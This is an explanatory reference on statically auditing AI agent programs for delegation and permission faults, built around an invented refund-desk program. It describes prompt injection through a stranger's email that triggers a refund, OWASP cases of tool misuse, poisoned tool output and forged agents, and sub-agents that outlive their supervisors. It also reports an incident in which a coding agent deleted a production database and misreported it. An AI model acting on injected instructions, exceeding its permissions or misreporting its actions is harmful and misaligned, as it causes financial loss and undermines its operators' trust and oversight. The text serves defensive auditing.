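# Static Analysis of Dependency Graphs and Delegation Permissions in AI Agents

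## What an agent program depends on and how authority passes through it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, a program that generates text, to choose actions. The software sends the model a request and a list of available actions. The model returns the name of an action and the values to use. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating until the model returns a final answer. The model's output can therefore trigger a database query or a refund if the list includes those actions.

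An agent depends on many other components, and a developer can connect them in a few lines of code. Static analysis, which examines a program's source code and settings without running it, can map these connections. The map is useful because an agent with few permissions of its own may be able to use many more through the agents and services it calls.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent program as software that developers write on top of an agent framework (a library of ready-made parts), such as LangGraph, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK. The definition excludes finished products such as Claude Code and agents that people assemble in low-code tools, because the paper's method analyzes source code.

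### The components

Each agent in such a program combines a model, a prompt with standing instructions that set the agent's role, and usually some tools. A tool is a function, database query or remote service that the agent can call. OpenAI's Agents SDK lets a developer turn any Python function into a tool and generates the description of the function's parameters that the model needs.

Other tools run outside the program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting programs to servers that offer tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of MCP development kits at more than 400 million a month. An MCP server can be a process on the same machine or a remote service run by somebody else. The program requests the server's list of tools at run time. Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) allows that list to change over time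 and to vary with the caller's authorisation, so the source code may name a server without showing what it can do.

Agents can also call other agents, often known as sub-agents when they do part of a larger task. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways to do this. A manager agent can use a specialist agent as a tool and write the reply itself after getting the result, or it can make a handoff, after which the specialist takes over the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the SDK presents handoffs to the model as tools, so a handoff to an agent named Refund Agent appears as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. By default, the receiving agent sees the whole conversation up to that point, including anything a stranger may have written in it. A developer can add a filter to cut down this history.

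Memory and guards also matter for security. Memory keeps information between steps or runs; the Agents SDK provides it as a session, which several agents can share. A guard is a control that can block or narrow an action, such as human approval, a permission check or a list of allowed recipients. Guards vary a good deal in strength. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it does not prescribe how to ask, so the developer of the connecting program determines whether anyone is asked. The SDK's guardrails, which validate an agent's inputs and outputs, can run in parallel with the agent, in which case an analyst has to find out whether the check finishes before the tool acts.

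### Reading the program without running it

Two standard products of static analysis are the call graph and the data-flow graph. A call graph has a node for each function and an edge from each function to every function it may call. Data-flow analysis traces a value from where it enters the program, say in a web form, through assignments and function arguments to see whether it can reach a sensitive operation such as deleting a file.

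Both work well on ordinary code but miss dependencies in an agent program. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that share a session. The developer gives the first, ResearchAgent, a web search tool by declaring `tools=[web_search]`, and lets it hand off to the second, OpsAgent, through a similar list, `handoffs=[...]`. OpsAgent has an email tool on an MCP server, with a setting that requires approval for every message. A user asks the program to search for recent updates and email a colleague about them.

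A call graph of this program contains a call to the constructor that creates ResearchAgent, with some lists as arguments. It contains no edge from ResearchAgent to web search or to OpsAgent, because no line of the program makes those calls. The framework makes them at run time, when it receives the model's output, looks up the tool with the matching name and runs it. An analyser that follows the program into the framework's code reaches a lookup whose key came from a model over the network. It either drops the edge or links the lookup to every tool in the program, in which case the graph no longer shows that ResearchAgent has no email tool of its own.

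Data-flow tracking breaks at the same point. A web page's text goes into the model's input and an email address comes out as a tool argument, with no assignment in the code connecting the two. Wang and colleagues conclude that conventional analysis can describe what happens inside a tool's code and still miss the calls from agents to tools and the handoffs between agents. An analyser needs rules for what `tools=[...]` and `handoffs=[...]` mean in each framework. They propose an agent dependency graph. Its nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and guards, and its edges are the bindings, possible transfers of control and possible flows of data among them.

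The behaviours are called "possible" because the source code does not show whether ResearchAgent will search the web on a given day, or whether it will hand off at all. Wang and colleagues therefore over-approximate by including every behaviour that the program's structure permits, even if some never occur. For security work, including too much is usually better than including too little. A record of past runs contains only the paths that the model happened to take, and an attacker is looking for one that it has not taken yet. Over-approximation produces false alarms, which somebody has to check. It can also miss behaviour that its model of the program leaves out, such as the use of a tool that an MCP server adds after the source code is analysed.

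### Permissions, credentials and delegation

A map of calls shows which components can start others. To judge whether a path is dangerous, an analyst also needs to know what each component on it may do. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as reading orders. To use that right, a program presents a credential, such as a password, access token or database login, to a service. The service may then check who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may perform the operation (authorisation).

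Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, warn against treating a valid token as proof that an agent has authority for the request it is making. With a plain API key (a secret string that grants access to whoever holds it), the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. Tokens with named scopes are better, but a scope such as `email.send` cannot specify the recipient or purpose of the message.

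Delegation means that one party lets another act on its behalf. Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in five layers: the human user, the operator who deploys the agent and supplies its credentials, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the services the agents call. A delegation chain is a series of handoffs or calls in which one component acts for another, and each step can lose information about the original request. For example, a user who types "triage these tickets" states a goal but sets no limit that software could check. The main agent gives a sub-agent a partial description of the task. The sub-agent then calls a service with a credential that identifies the program but not the user, so the service receives a properly authenticated request with no record of whose task it serves.

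The standard protection is attenuation, which means narrowing authority at a hop so that the receiver gets no more than the sender was granted. For instance, a sub-agent that summarises documents should not inherit the right to change them. A permission boundary is any point on the chain where a component checks or narrows authority.

In an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, an author who is developing his own delegation protocol proposes a stricter rule, that a sub-agent should get strictly fewer permissions than its parent. His own example does not fit the rule. A payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to execute it. Only the banking agent needs the authority to move money, so it has a permission that the bookkeeping agent lacks. This design is sensible, provided that the banking agent verifies that the request comes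 from an authorised bookkeeper.

Distinguishing the authority that arrives with a request from the authority a component itself holds resolves the puzzle. Attenuation limits only the authority that arrives with the request, so if the banking agent skips its check, anyone who can get a message to it can move money using the agent's own credentials.

### The confused deputy

This failure is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler and name a file for its optional debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file called STAT, in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A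 user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

A confused deputy is a privileged component that, at a caller's prompting, uses its own authority to do something the caller has no right to do. In Hardy's account, a compiler ran with authority from both the user and its licence, but had no way to specify which to use for each file.

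He considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. Banning output to other directories would have broken legitimate uses. Checking for the name BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and someone would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The staff did add a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

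Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to BILL would have no capability for that file to pass. Hardy worked for a company that built a capability-based operating system, so he had a stake in this remedy, but his diagnosis of the problem does not depend on it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave what they describe as the first formal characterisation of freedom from such attacks. They related it to information-flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted data not influence trusted operations.

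An agent that reads mail has a worse version of the compiler's problem. Tymshare's user controlled one file name, whereas the text an agent reads can affect which tool the model picks and every argument passed to it. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, since the agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority. They point out that an inbox is both a resource to protect and a source of hostile instructions. They recommend that software treat a model's output as one input to the authorisation decision, not as the decision itself.

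Part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is based on the same reasoning. A server may give out an identifier for something it stores, such as a shopping basket, and the guidance calls this identifier "a name, not a capability". A server that authenticates its callers should check their right to the basket on every call. At Tymshare, BILL was also a name, but the system checked only the compiler's right to the file, not the user's.

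### The refund desk

The refund desk is an invented program, small enough to analyse by hand. It answers customer mail for an online shop. In simplified code in the style of the OpenAI Agents SDK it looks like this:

```python
session = SQLiteSession("case-notes")

@function_tool
def read_mail(message_id: str) -> str: ...       # mail.read

@function_tool
def query_orders(sql: str) -> str: ...           # orders.read, orders.write

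@function_tool
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: float) -> str: ...   # refund.create

send_email = HostedMCPTool(                      # mail.send
    tool_config={"server_label": "mail", "server_url": "...",
                 "require_approval": "always"})

notify  = Agent(name="Notify", instructions="...",
                tools=[send_email])
billing = Agent(name="Billing", instructions="...",
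                tools=[query_orders, issue_refund], handoffs=[notify])
intake  = Agent(name="Intake", instructions="...",
                tools=[read_mail], handoffs=[billing])

await Runner.run(intake, "Handle the new message.", session=session)
```

The comments on the right give the permission behind each tool. Real source code seldom contains such comments, so an analyst has to find the permissions in the configuration of the database, the payment service and the mail server.

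| Agent | Tool | Permission | Guard on the tool | Agent's handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | `read_mail` | mail.read | none | to Billing |
| Billing | `query_orders` | orders.read, orders.write | none | to Notify |
| Billing | `issue_refund` | refund.create | none | to Notify |
| Notify | `send_email` (MCP server) | mail.send | human approval | none |

Despite its name, `query_orders` can also change orders, because its database role allows it. The agents are linked through the session as well as through handoffs. Intake writes its case notes to the session, and Notify reads them when it drafts a reply.

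In a typical request, a customer writes to ask when an order will arrive. Intake reads the message, writes a note to the session and hands off to Billing. Billing looks up the delivery date and hands off to Notify, which drafts an answer. An employee approves the draft and the mail server sends it. This request needs three permissions: mail.read, orders.read and mail.send.

But anyone can email the shop, including people who have never bought anything there. Such a person has no login for the order database and no key to the payment service, and the code contains no instruction for Intake to pay a refund. Judging only from the source code and configuration, what can a stranger's email cause this program to do?

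## Classifying the faults to look for

A stranger's email may be able to trigger a refund, because Intake reads the message and hands off to Billing, which can call `issue_refund` without anyone's approval. An auditor who notices this path has to describe it so that a developer can fix it and a manager can compare it with other problems. Published classifications provide names for such faults. They are also useful as checklists, because an auditor focused on permissions can easily forget to check shared memory.

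The best-known classifications cover different things. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists risks to organisations that run agents. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues mistakes in the code and design of software and hardware. ATLAS catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems and the harm they aim for. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains both CWE and ATLAS.

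### The OWASP list

OWASP is a non-profit foundation known for its list of common web vulnerabilities. In December 2025 it published a list for AI agents, with contributions from more than 100 experts and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the ten categories and named an incident for six of them.

| Number | Category | What goes wrong | Incident named |
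|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions turn an agent to somebody else's goal | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act far beyond its intended scope | none |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent uses at run time | GitHub MCP exploit |
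| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Text in ordinary language leads an agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted information changes an agent's behaviour long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | none |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more damage at each | none |
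| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | none |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose or conceals what it did | Replit |

The two categories closest to delegation, ASI03 and ASI07, have no named incident. This is only weak evidence that such faults are rare, because an investigator who finds that a hidden instruction led an agent to delete files will probably classify the case as goal hijack or tool misuse, even if an inherited credential made the deletion possible.

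The categories overlap because some describe a cause, such as a poisoned component, and others describe a consequence, such as a cascade. Their names have also changed. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the list's co-lead, still includes draft names such as "Agent Behavior Hijack", so matching findings by category number is safer. The deck has a worked example for each category, and four of them are directly relevant to a dependency graph.

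**Tool misuse** can happen even when every permission is correct. In Sotiropoulos's example, a tool on an MCP server accepts requests in ordinary language, such as to clean up old items and summarise the result. An attacker's input tricks the agent into treating valid records as old, so it deletes them. The agent then sends the affected data outside the organisation with an email tool it is also permitted to use. An auditor checking each tool separately might approve both, because much of the harm comes from having them on the same path. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes excess privilege among the causes of tool misuse, so a tool with too many permissions can belong here as well as under ASI03.

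**Identity and privilege abuse** covers at least two patterns that need different searches. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful GitHub token. During a handoff, the token leaks to an agent that should have few privileges, and an attacker's request leads that agent to delete a private repository or make it public. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, includes a case where a low-privilege agent relays a valid-looking instruction to a high-privilege one.

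Both sources call their case a confused deputy. An auditor looking for the leaked token case should look for a credential flowing from one agent to another. No credential moves in the relayed instruction case, because the receiving agent uses its own. The graph shows only a handoff to an agent with more authority, as between Intake and Billing in the refund desk.

**Supply chain** faults are harder to catch in agent programs than in ordinary ones, because an agent may load tools, prompts and descriptions of other agents while it runs. Sotiropoulos recommends signed manifests (component lists that a program can check for tampering), pinned versions and isolation for third-party MCP tools.

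These measures would not stop the attack in his example. There, an attacker crafts metadata that makes a GitHub tool return text suggesting further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. The tool server could be genuine and unmodified, so an auditor needs to assess a server's identity and the trustworthiness of its output separately.

**Insecure inter-agent communication** lets an attacker forge, alter or replay messages between agents. Sotiropoulos's example uses A2A, a protocol through which agents on different systems exchange tasks. An attacker copies the descriptor that identifies a legitimate agent and uses it to register a fake agent. Other agents then send the fake agent privileged instructions, which the attacker can read or change. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* adds that replaying an old delegation message can restore access that the original sender no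 longer has.

The refund desk's agents run in one program, so they send each other no network messages that someone could forge. However, PointGuard AI also counts shared memory as a communication channel, and anyone who can write to the desk's `case-notes` session can add text to Notify's input.

A dependency graph helps more with some of the remaining categories than with others. According to Sotiropoulos, the coding agent in the Replit incident invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then produced misleading responses about it. No graph would have predicted the invented task, but one that included permissions could have shown that the agent was able to delete the database, which a developer can change.

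### CWE and ATLAS

A CWE entry describes a type of mistake, such as a missing authorisation check, regardless of who might exploit it. This suits static analysis, which can find the mistake but cannot observe an attacker. It also helps the developer fix the mistake, because the entry usually points to something missing or wrong in the program.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to apply CWE to an agent program. The researchers' tool builds a graph of an agent's components and attaches weakness categories to the nodes. In Aider, for example, an open-source coding assistant, one model can plan changes and another can edit the files. The call that passes the plan to the editing model includes the argument `preproc=False`, which switches off a check on the planning model's output. The researchers label the node CWE-693, the entry for protection mechanism failure. Some of the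 tool's findings have received CVE identifiers, which are numbers for specific flaws in specific products.

They use the OWASP list at an earlier stage. They turned its ten categories into ten sets of search instructions, which a coding agent applies to the source code. This division is sensible because the OWASP categories are broad enough to guide a search, while a CWE entry is narrow enough to describe a result.

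CWE is less convenient when a fault comes from a combination of components. In the refund desk, it is reasonable for Intake to hand off to Billing and for Billing to issue refunds. The fault is that nothing checks the request between the email and the refund. An auditor has to decide which component should have checked it before choosing a CWE entry.

ATLAS is organised around an attacker's aims, which it calls tactics, and the techniques that serve them. Its entries include prompt injection and several kinds of external harm, such as financial loss. It is most useful for planning a test attack or writing up a real one, because it names the steps in order. An ATLAS label on a static finding is a prediction of how somebody might exploit the fault.

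### Starting from the deployment

Another approach starts with how an organisation has arranged its agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, takes this approach. It distinguishes a risk factor, a condition that makes failure more likely, from a failure mode, a specific way of failing. An organisation can have a risk factor and still run its agents successfully. A handoff in a dependency graph is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it is not yet a fault.

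The most relevant risk factor is inter-agent delegation. It applies whenever agents can give work to other agents and nothing checks again at each step that the person or organisation they act for has authorised the request. Reid and colleagues link it to two failure modes.

One fault is the confused deputy. They argue that language models are especially prone to it because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them. They also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission creates a new agent to take the forbidden action. The controls they list are narrowing permissions at each delegation step and checking authorisation afresh at every privileged action, including after delays and retries.

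The other is a sub-agent that outlives its supervisor. Something terminates the supervising agent, but the sub-agents it launched keep running with nobody watching them. Reid and colleagues call these both "orphaned" and "unauthorised" instances. "Orphaned" is the clearer term, since the sub-agents may have had proper authorisation when they started. The suggested controls are:

- a shutdown signal that passes from each agent to the agents it launched
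- a time limit after which an agent stops by itself
- caps on the number of sub-agents, their use of resources and the rate at which they call services

An auditor can look for this fault in source code by finding each place where the program launches an agent at run time, then checking whether the parent's shutdown code reaches that agent and whether the agent has a time limit. The refund desk declares its three agents in advance and launches no others, so it does not have this fault, but a related weakness could still affect it. Reid and colleagues warn that revoking a permission during a long task must interrupt the agents, and a single check at the start will not do that.

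Reid and colleagues also classify deployments by the governance that the interacting agents share, beginning with systems where one organisation governs every agent. The shop's refund desk seems to belong in this first category. But if a customer uses their own agent to write to the shop, the system now includes an agent that the shop does not control, and the failures of less governed settings become possible.

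The framework lists selected risks without measuring how often they occur. The companies its researchers consulted rarely built systems of deliberately connected agents. Coding agents were an exception because they already start worker agents for parts of a task. Orphaned sub-agents are therefore probably a more pressing concern in coding than in customer service.

### One refund under three schemes

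Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction to refund order 1042 in full. Intake includes the instruction in its handoff, Billing calls `issue_refund`, and the payment service accepts the call because it carries the shop's key.

This fits three categories on the OWASP list. The email changes the agent's goal (ASI01), Billing uses a legitimate tool harmfully (ASI02), and Intake, which has no permission to issue refunds, gets Billing to issue one (ASI03). An auditor counting categories would report three problems, although one check before the refund could prevent all of them.

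CWE has two plausible entries. CWE-862, missing authorization, applies if the auditor expects `issue_refund` to check whether the sender is entitled to the money. CWE-441, whose title includes "Confused Deputy", covers a program that forwards a request without preserving its original source. This entry also fits, because the payment service receives the shop's key but no information about the stranger. In ATLAS terms, the attacker uses prompt injection and causes financial harm.

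The schemes overlap in the mechanisms they describe. Goal hijack and prompt injection are the same event, and ASI03 and CWE-441 both describe a confused deputy. The schemes differ on whether a fault can exist without an attack. If Billing misreads an honest complaint and refunds the wrong order, the missing check is still a CWE weakness, but the incident falls outside ATLAS because there is no adversary.

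The labels also suggest different repairs. Someone who reads only the ATLAS label may try to filter hostile emails, and a filter will miss some. The CWE label leads to a check on the refund itself, which works whatever the email contains. A static audit should therefore use the CWE weakness as the main entry, with the OWASP number and the ATLAS technique as tags.

### From a fault to a pattern in the graph

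None of these schemes specifies what to search for in an agent dependency graph, so the table below does this for six faults. The table is a synthesis made for this reference, not a published standard. "Deployment data" means facts kept outside the source code, such as database roles and token scopes. "Run" means executing the program or querying a live server.

| Fault | Pattern in the graph | Seen in code | Needs deployment data | Needs a run |
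|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permission on a tool | A tool has a permission that its task does not require | The tool's purpose and the operations it can request | Yes: the role or token scope behind the tool | No |
| Unguarded path to a privileged tool | A path leads from an outside input to a privileged tool with no adequate guard on it | Handoffs, tool lists and approval settings | Sometimes: checks inside the remote service | Only to show that the model will take the path |
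| Authority widened at a handoff | The receiving agent can do something the sender cannot, and nothing checks the request | Handoffs, tool lists and checks in the program | Yes: the credentials each agent uses | No |
| Untrusted data reaching a privileged argument | Data flows from an outside source through a model into an argument of a sensitive operation | Sources, arguments and validation code | Sometimes: who can write to the source | Only to show that the model passes on an attacker's value |
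| Shared memory crossing a trust boundary | An agent that reads outside content writes to memory that a more privileged agent reads | Which agents share a session or store | Sometimes: who else can write to the store | Only to show that planted text changes a later action |
| Unverified tool server | An agent uses a server whose operator or version nobody has verified | The server's address and any pinned version | Yes: who operates it and how it authenticates callers | Yes: the tools it offers at present |

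A match in the graph is a candidate that becomes a finding only if the evidence supports it. Both handoffs in the refund desk match because the receiving agent has a permission the sender lacks, which is true of nearly every handoff to a specialist. Billing hands off to Notify, which can send mail, but an employee approves every message. On the present evidence, the only fault is Intake's handoff to Billing, which can issue refunds without anyone's approval.

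Source code alone may not be enough to determine whether a tool has excess permission. If an administrator gave `query_orders` a read-only database role, the tool could no longer change orders, and the fault would disappear without any edit to the program.

The auditor can report a fault without running the agent if a run would only show that the model takes the path. A successful test attack is strong evidence that the path works, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the path is safe, because different wording or a newer model might produce another result.

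Checking a tool server may require all three kinds of evidence. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that has rules for all ten OWASP categories and reads MCP configuration files for unverified servers and missing authentication. A separate inspection command connects to a running server and checks the tool descriptions for hidden instructions without executing the tools. For the refund desk's mail server, the source code shows an address and a setting that requires approval. The auditor would have to ask the shop who operates the server, and query the server to learn whether it still offers `send_email`.

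## Listing the agents, models, tools and data stores

An auditor must know that the refund desk uses a mail server before questioning its use, so the practical work starts with an inventory of every agent, prompt, model, tool, data store and guard in the program. A machine-readable inventory is called an agent bill of materials (agent BOM), after the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the packages in a program.

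### Which files to read

Most of the inventory comes from the source code, where the program creates its agents and lists their tools. The rest comes from files that a code reviewer may skip because they look like settings or documentation.

| Files | What they add to the inventory |
|---|---|
| Source code | Agents, tool functions, handoffs, sessions and approval settings |
| Framework configuration | Agents and tasks that the framework loads from a settings file, as CrewAI can do from YAML |
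| MCP configuration | The address or launch command of each server, and the names of the secrets it receives |
| Prompts | Standing instructions, including any that mention tools or other agents |
| Skills | Packaged instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extend what an agent can do |
| Deployment manifests | Environment variables, service accounts and network access |
| Lock files | The exact version of the framework and of every other package |

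Auditors need to read every part of a skill. Wang and colleagues cite research on malicious skills that spread harmful behaviour across prompts, code, manifests and configuration, so an auditor who checks only the scripts may find nothing wrong.

The same component can also appear under several names. The refund desk's mail server is `send_email` in one line of code, `mail` in its label and a web address in its settings. It helps to pick one identifier, preferably the address, and record the other names beside it. Otherwise the list may count one server three times or combine two different servers labelled `mail` into one entry.

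### What to record about each component

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a format with ten groups of fields, ranging from the agent's owner to its audit logs. An audit of delegation can start with a smaller set:

- the owner, who can answer questions and make a repair
- the version, or for a prompt a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text, which changes if anyone edits it)
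- the credential the component uses and the scope of that credential, but never the secret itself
- the side effects, meaning whatever the component can change outside the program
- the agents that may call it, and any guard on the call

The format lets an author mark a field as unknown, not applicable or inherited from another document. Without these labels, a later reader can't tell whether a blank under "approval" means that the tool needs no approval or that nobody checked.

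### What no file shows

Even a careful auditor will leave some entries unknown. An MCP server's tools can change, so the best available record is the list the server returned on a particular date, with a hash of each tool's description. If a later query gives a different hash, the description has changed and the auditor should read it again.

A program can also assemble an agent's tool list while it runs, for instance from a database table of the features a customer has paid for. Wang and colleagues give this dynamic binding as one reason their analyser missed some risks. Even when the code doesn't show which tools are on the list, the inventory should record that the agent gets tools and where the list comes from.

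Credentials have a similar gap. A manifest may show that a tool logs in as `orders_app` without showing what that role may do.

### How an agent BOM differs from the older kinds

An SBOM of the refund desk would list the Agents SDK, a database driver and other packages. An AI BOM would add the model and any training data the provider discloses. Neither has an obvious place to record that Billing can issue refunds without approval.

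Dutta and Moharir measured this difference by scoring four formats on 16 kinds of information, with half a point for partial coverage. SBOMs scored 1, AI BOMs 1.5, machine-learning BOMs 2 and their own AgentRiskBOM 14. They chose the 16 kinds themselves, and all three older formats scored zero on 13 of them, so the margin mostly reflects that choice. The comparison is more useful as a list of what the older formats leave out, such as tool permissions, approval gates and credential scope.

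An agent BOM needs to record bindings, which are the connections between components, as well as the components themselves. The refund desk has three agents and four tools, which make 12 possible agent-tool pairs, and its program declares four of them. Without bindings, the same component list fits any selection of those 12 pairs, which gives 2¹² or 4,096 different programs. These include programs in which Intake, the agent that reads strangers' email, can issue refunds directly, and programs in which no agent can issue refunds.

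### Four tools on 100 projects

Wang and colleagues tested how well existing tools recover bindings. They compared AgentFlow, their own analyser, with BOM generators from Cisco, Trusera and Drako on 100 open-source Python projects, 20 for each of five frameworks. Trusera's and Drako's tools parse the code's syntax, while Cisco's combines parsing with a language model. AgentFlow also traces each name in a tool list back to its definition.

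| Tool | Projects analysed | Agents | Tools, MCP servers and skills | All components | Bindings of the five named kinds | All relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | 98 | 784 | 565 | 2,295 | 926 | 1,008 |
| Drako | 100 | 141 | 194 | 971 | none | 107 |
| Trusera | 100 | none | none | 3,615 | none | none |
| Cisco | 100 | 17 | 4 | 141 | 20 | 22 |

The five named kinds of binding connect an agent to a capability (a tool, MCP server or skill), a prompt, a model, a memory store or another agent. The figure of 926 is the sum of AgentFlow's five columns in the paper's results.

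Trusera's tool produced the longest inventory but no bindings. Most entries are models, software packages and related items, so the inventory may help someone track vulnerable packages but not trace a refund.

The paper's text says that Drako's tool produced no explicit binding relationships, but its table lists 107 relationships for the tool. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The total probably includes relationships outside the five kinds, since AgentFlow's total also exceeds the sum of its columns, by 82, and Cisco's by two. If so, Drako's tool did connect some components, but none of the connections shows which agent can call which tool. Someone choosing a scanner should run it on a small program and look at the relationships it outputs.

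The comparison favours AgentFlow because its developers designed the schema and ran the test. They also checked AgentFlow's BOMs by hand for errors, but the paper gives no accuracy figure. The counts can't show how many of the 784 agents are real, or how many agents each tool missed.

AgentFlow found 565 capabilities but only 403 bindings between an agent and a capability. Even if all 82 unlabelled relationships were also such bindings, at least 80 capabilities would have no agent attached. Some may be tools that no agent uses, and others may have bindings that the analyser missed. An auditor would have to read the code to find out. The test still supports the narrower conclusion that the other three tools reported almost nothing about who can call what.

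### Recording changes in authority, and recorded behaviour

Two research formats go beyond a list of components and bindings. AgentRiskBOM focuses on what an agent may do and on detecting changes to it. Dutta and Moharir call a change in an agent's powers "authority drift" when it can happen while the agent's model, code and packages appear to stay the same. At the refund desk, changing `require_approval` from `"always"` to `"never"` would let Notify send mail without approval, but the desk's SBOM would not change.

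Dutta and Moharir wrote AgentRiskBOM files for 13 open-source agents, including Aider and AutoGPT, then altered the files at random by, for example, adding tools or removing approval gates. Their comparison program found all 33 alterations and labelled each correctly. The task was fairly easy because they had made the changes in the structured files that the program compares. The result shows that a build system can catch a declared change before release, but the test didn't measure whether developers would declare their changes, and Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations. Generating as many fields as possible from the code would reduce this problem.

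The format also yields a risk score based on six inputs, including autonomy, data sensitivity and weak governance. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents in a broadly similar order (rank correlation 0.73), but the two formulas assigned the same label, such as "Moderate" or "Elevated", only 46% of the time. The score is reasonable for deciding which agent to review first, but it would be a poor basis for approving an agent.

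*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Agent-BOM, which has a similar name but a different purpose. Agent-BOM is a graph with two layers. The static layer contains agents, models, prompts, tools, skills, code and long-term memory, with typed edges such as `uses_model` and `loads_tool`. The runtime layer contains the outside content that came in during a particular execution, along with the agent's goal, context, decision and action. Other edges connect the layers or record that one agent delegated a task to another.

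The second layer lets an investigator distinguish events that could look the same in an ordinary log. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent deleting a file, either because the user asked it to or because a poisoned document led it to. With Agent-BOM, the investigator traces the suspicious event back to its source and forward to its effects, then checks attributes such as the source's trust level and whether a user confirmed the action.

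The researchers built these graphs from live runs, using a plugin for an agent product called OpenClaw, and reconstructed four staged attacks. Agent-BOM is therefore an audit record, and its runtime layer cannot be produced from source code. It can still improve a static inventory by revealing tools that a run used but the inventory lacks. A tool's absence from the runs is much weaker evidence that the inventory should leave it out.

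### The state of the standard formats

Organisations that exchange BOMs mostly need a format that other people's software can read. The two main candidates are CycloneDX, which OWASP develops and the standards body Ecma International publishes, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project. As of early October 2026, neither had a confirmed final release with dedicated support for agent permissions.

In August 2026, the latest version on OWASP CycloneDX's release list was 1.7, from October 2025. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* lists version 2.0 as planned for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. The new version is meant to declare what an agent is allowed to do, which tools it can call and where it needs human approval, and to record its observed behaviour separately. This would cover much of what a delegation audit needs, but the announcement is promotional, so an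 auditor should wait for the schema.

Older versions can already hold a rough agent BOM. OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, a draft still marked as work in progress, includes an example in version 1.6 that binds a finance agent to a web search tool and a Python tool. The same pattern applied to Billing would look like this:

```json
"dependencies": [
  {
    "ref": "agent:billing",
    "dependsOn": ["tool:query_orders", "tool:issue_refund", "agent:notify"]
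  }
]
```

This shows what Billing can reach directly. But `dependsOn` records a handoff the same way as a tool call, and it has no place for a guard. The draft puts details such as a tool's read-only scope in free-form name-value pairs, which another organisation's software may not be able to interpret.

SPDX is also being revised. SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate of version 3.1 in January, for testing, and warned that features might change. Its news page showed no later specification release by 9 September. Sources differ somewhat on whether the AI and dataset profile already covers agents. An abstract in Calendify's *SBOMS and supply chains* lists "AI Agent" and "Prompt" as already added to the profile, but the slides for the same talk, *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), put agentic AI on the roadmap for the second release candidate. The slides also show that the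 number of relationship types has grown from 59 to 76, which may help with bindings once the types are stable.

TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 other organisations have raised the minimum number of fields in a software bill of materials (SBOM) from seven to 17. The baseline covers AI systems but creates no legal requirement. The additions the article names, such as digital signatures and component hashes, help a buyer trust the list but do not show what an agent is permitted to do.

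For now, it is sensible to keep the inventory in a simple schema with explicit bindings and export it to whichever standard a customer requests.

### The refund desk's inventory

The refund desk's inventory fits in one table. The last column lists questions for the people who run the shop's systems.

| Component | Who can use it | Credential and permission | Side effects | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
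| Intake, Billing and Notify, each with its own prompt | The program starts Intake; Intake hands off to Billing, and Billing to Notify | Those of their tools | Those of their tools | Owner of each prompt |
| Language model | All three agents | Model provider's key | None directly | Model and version |
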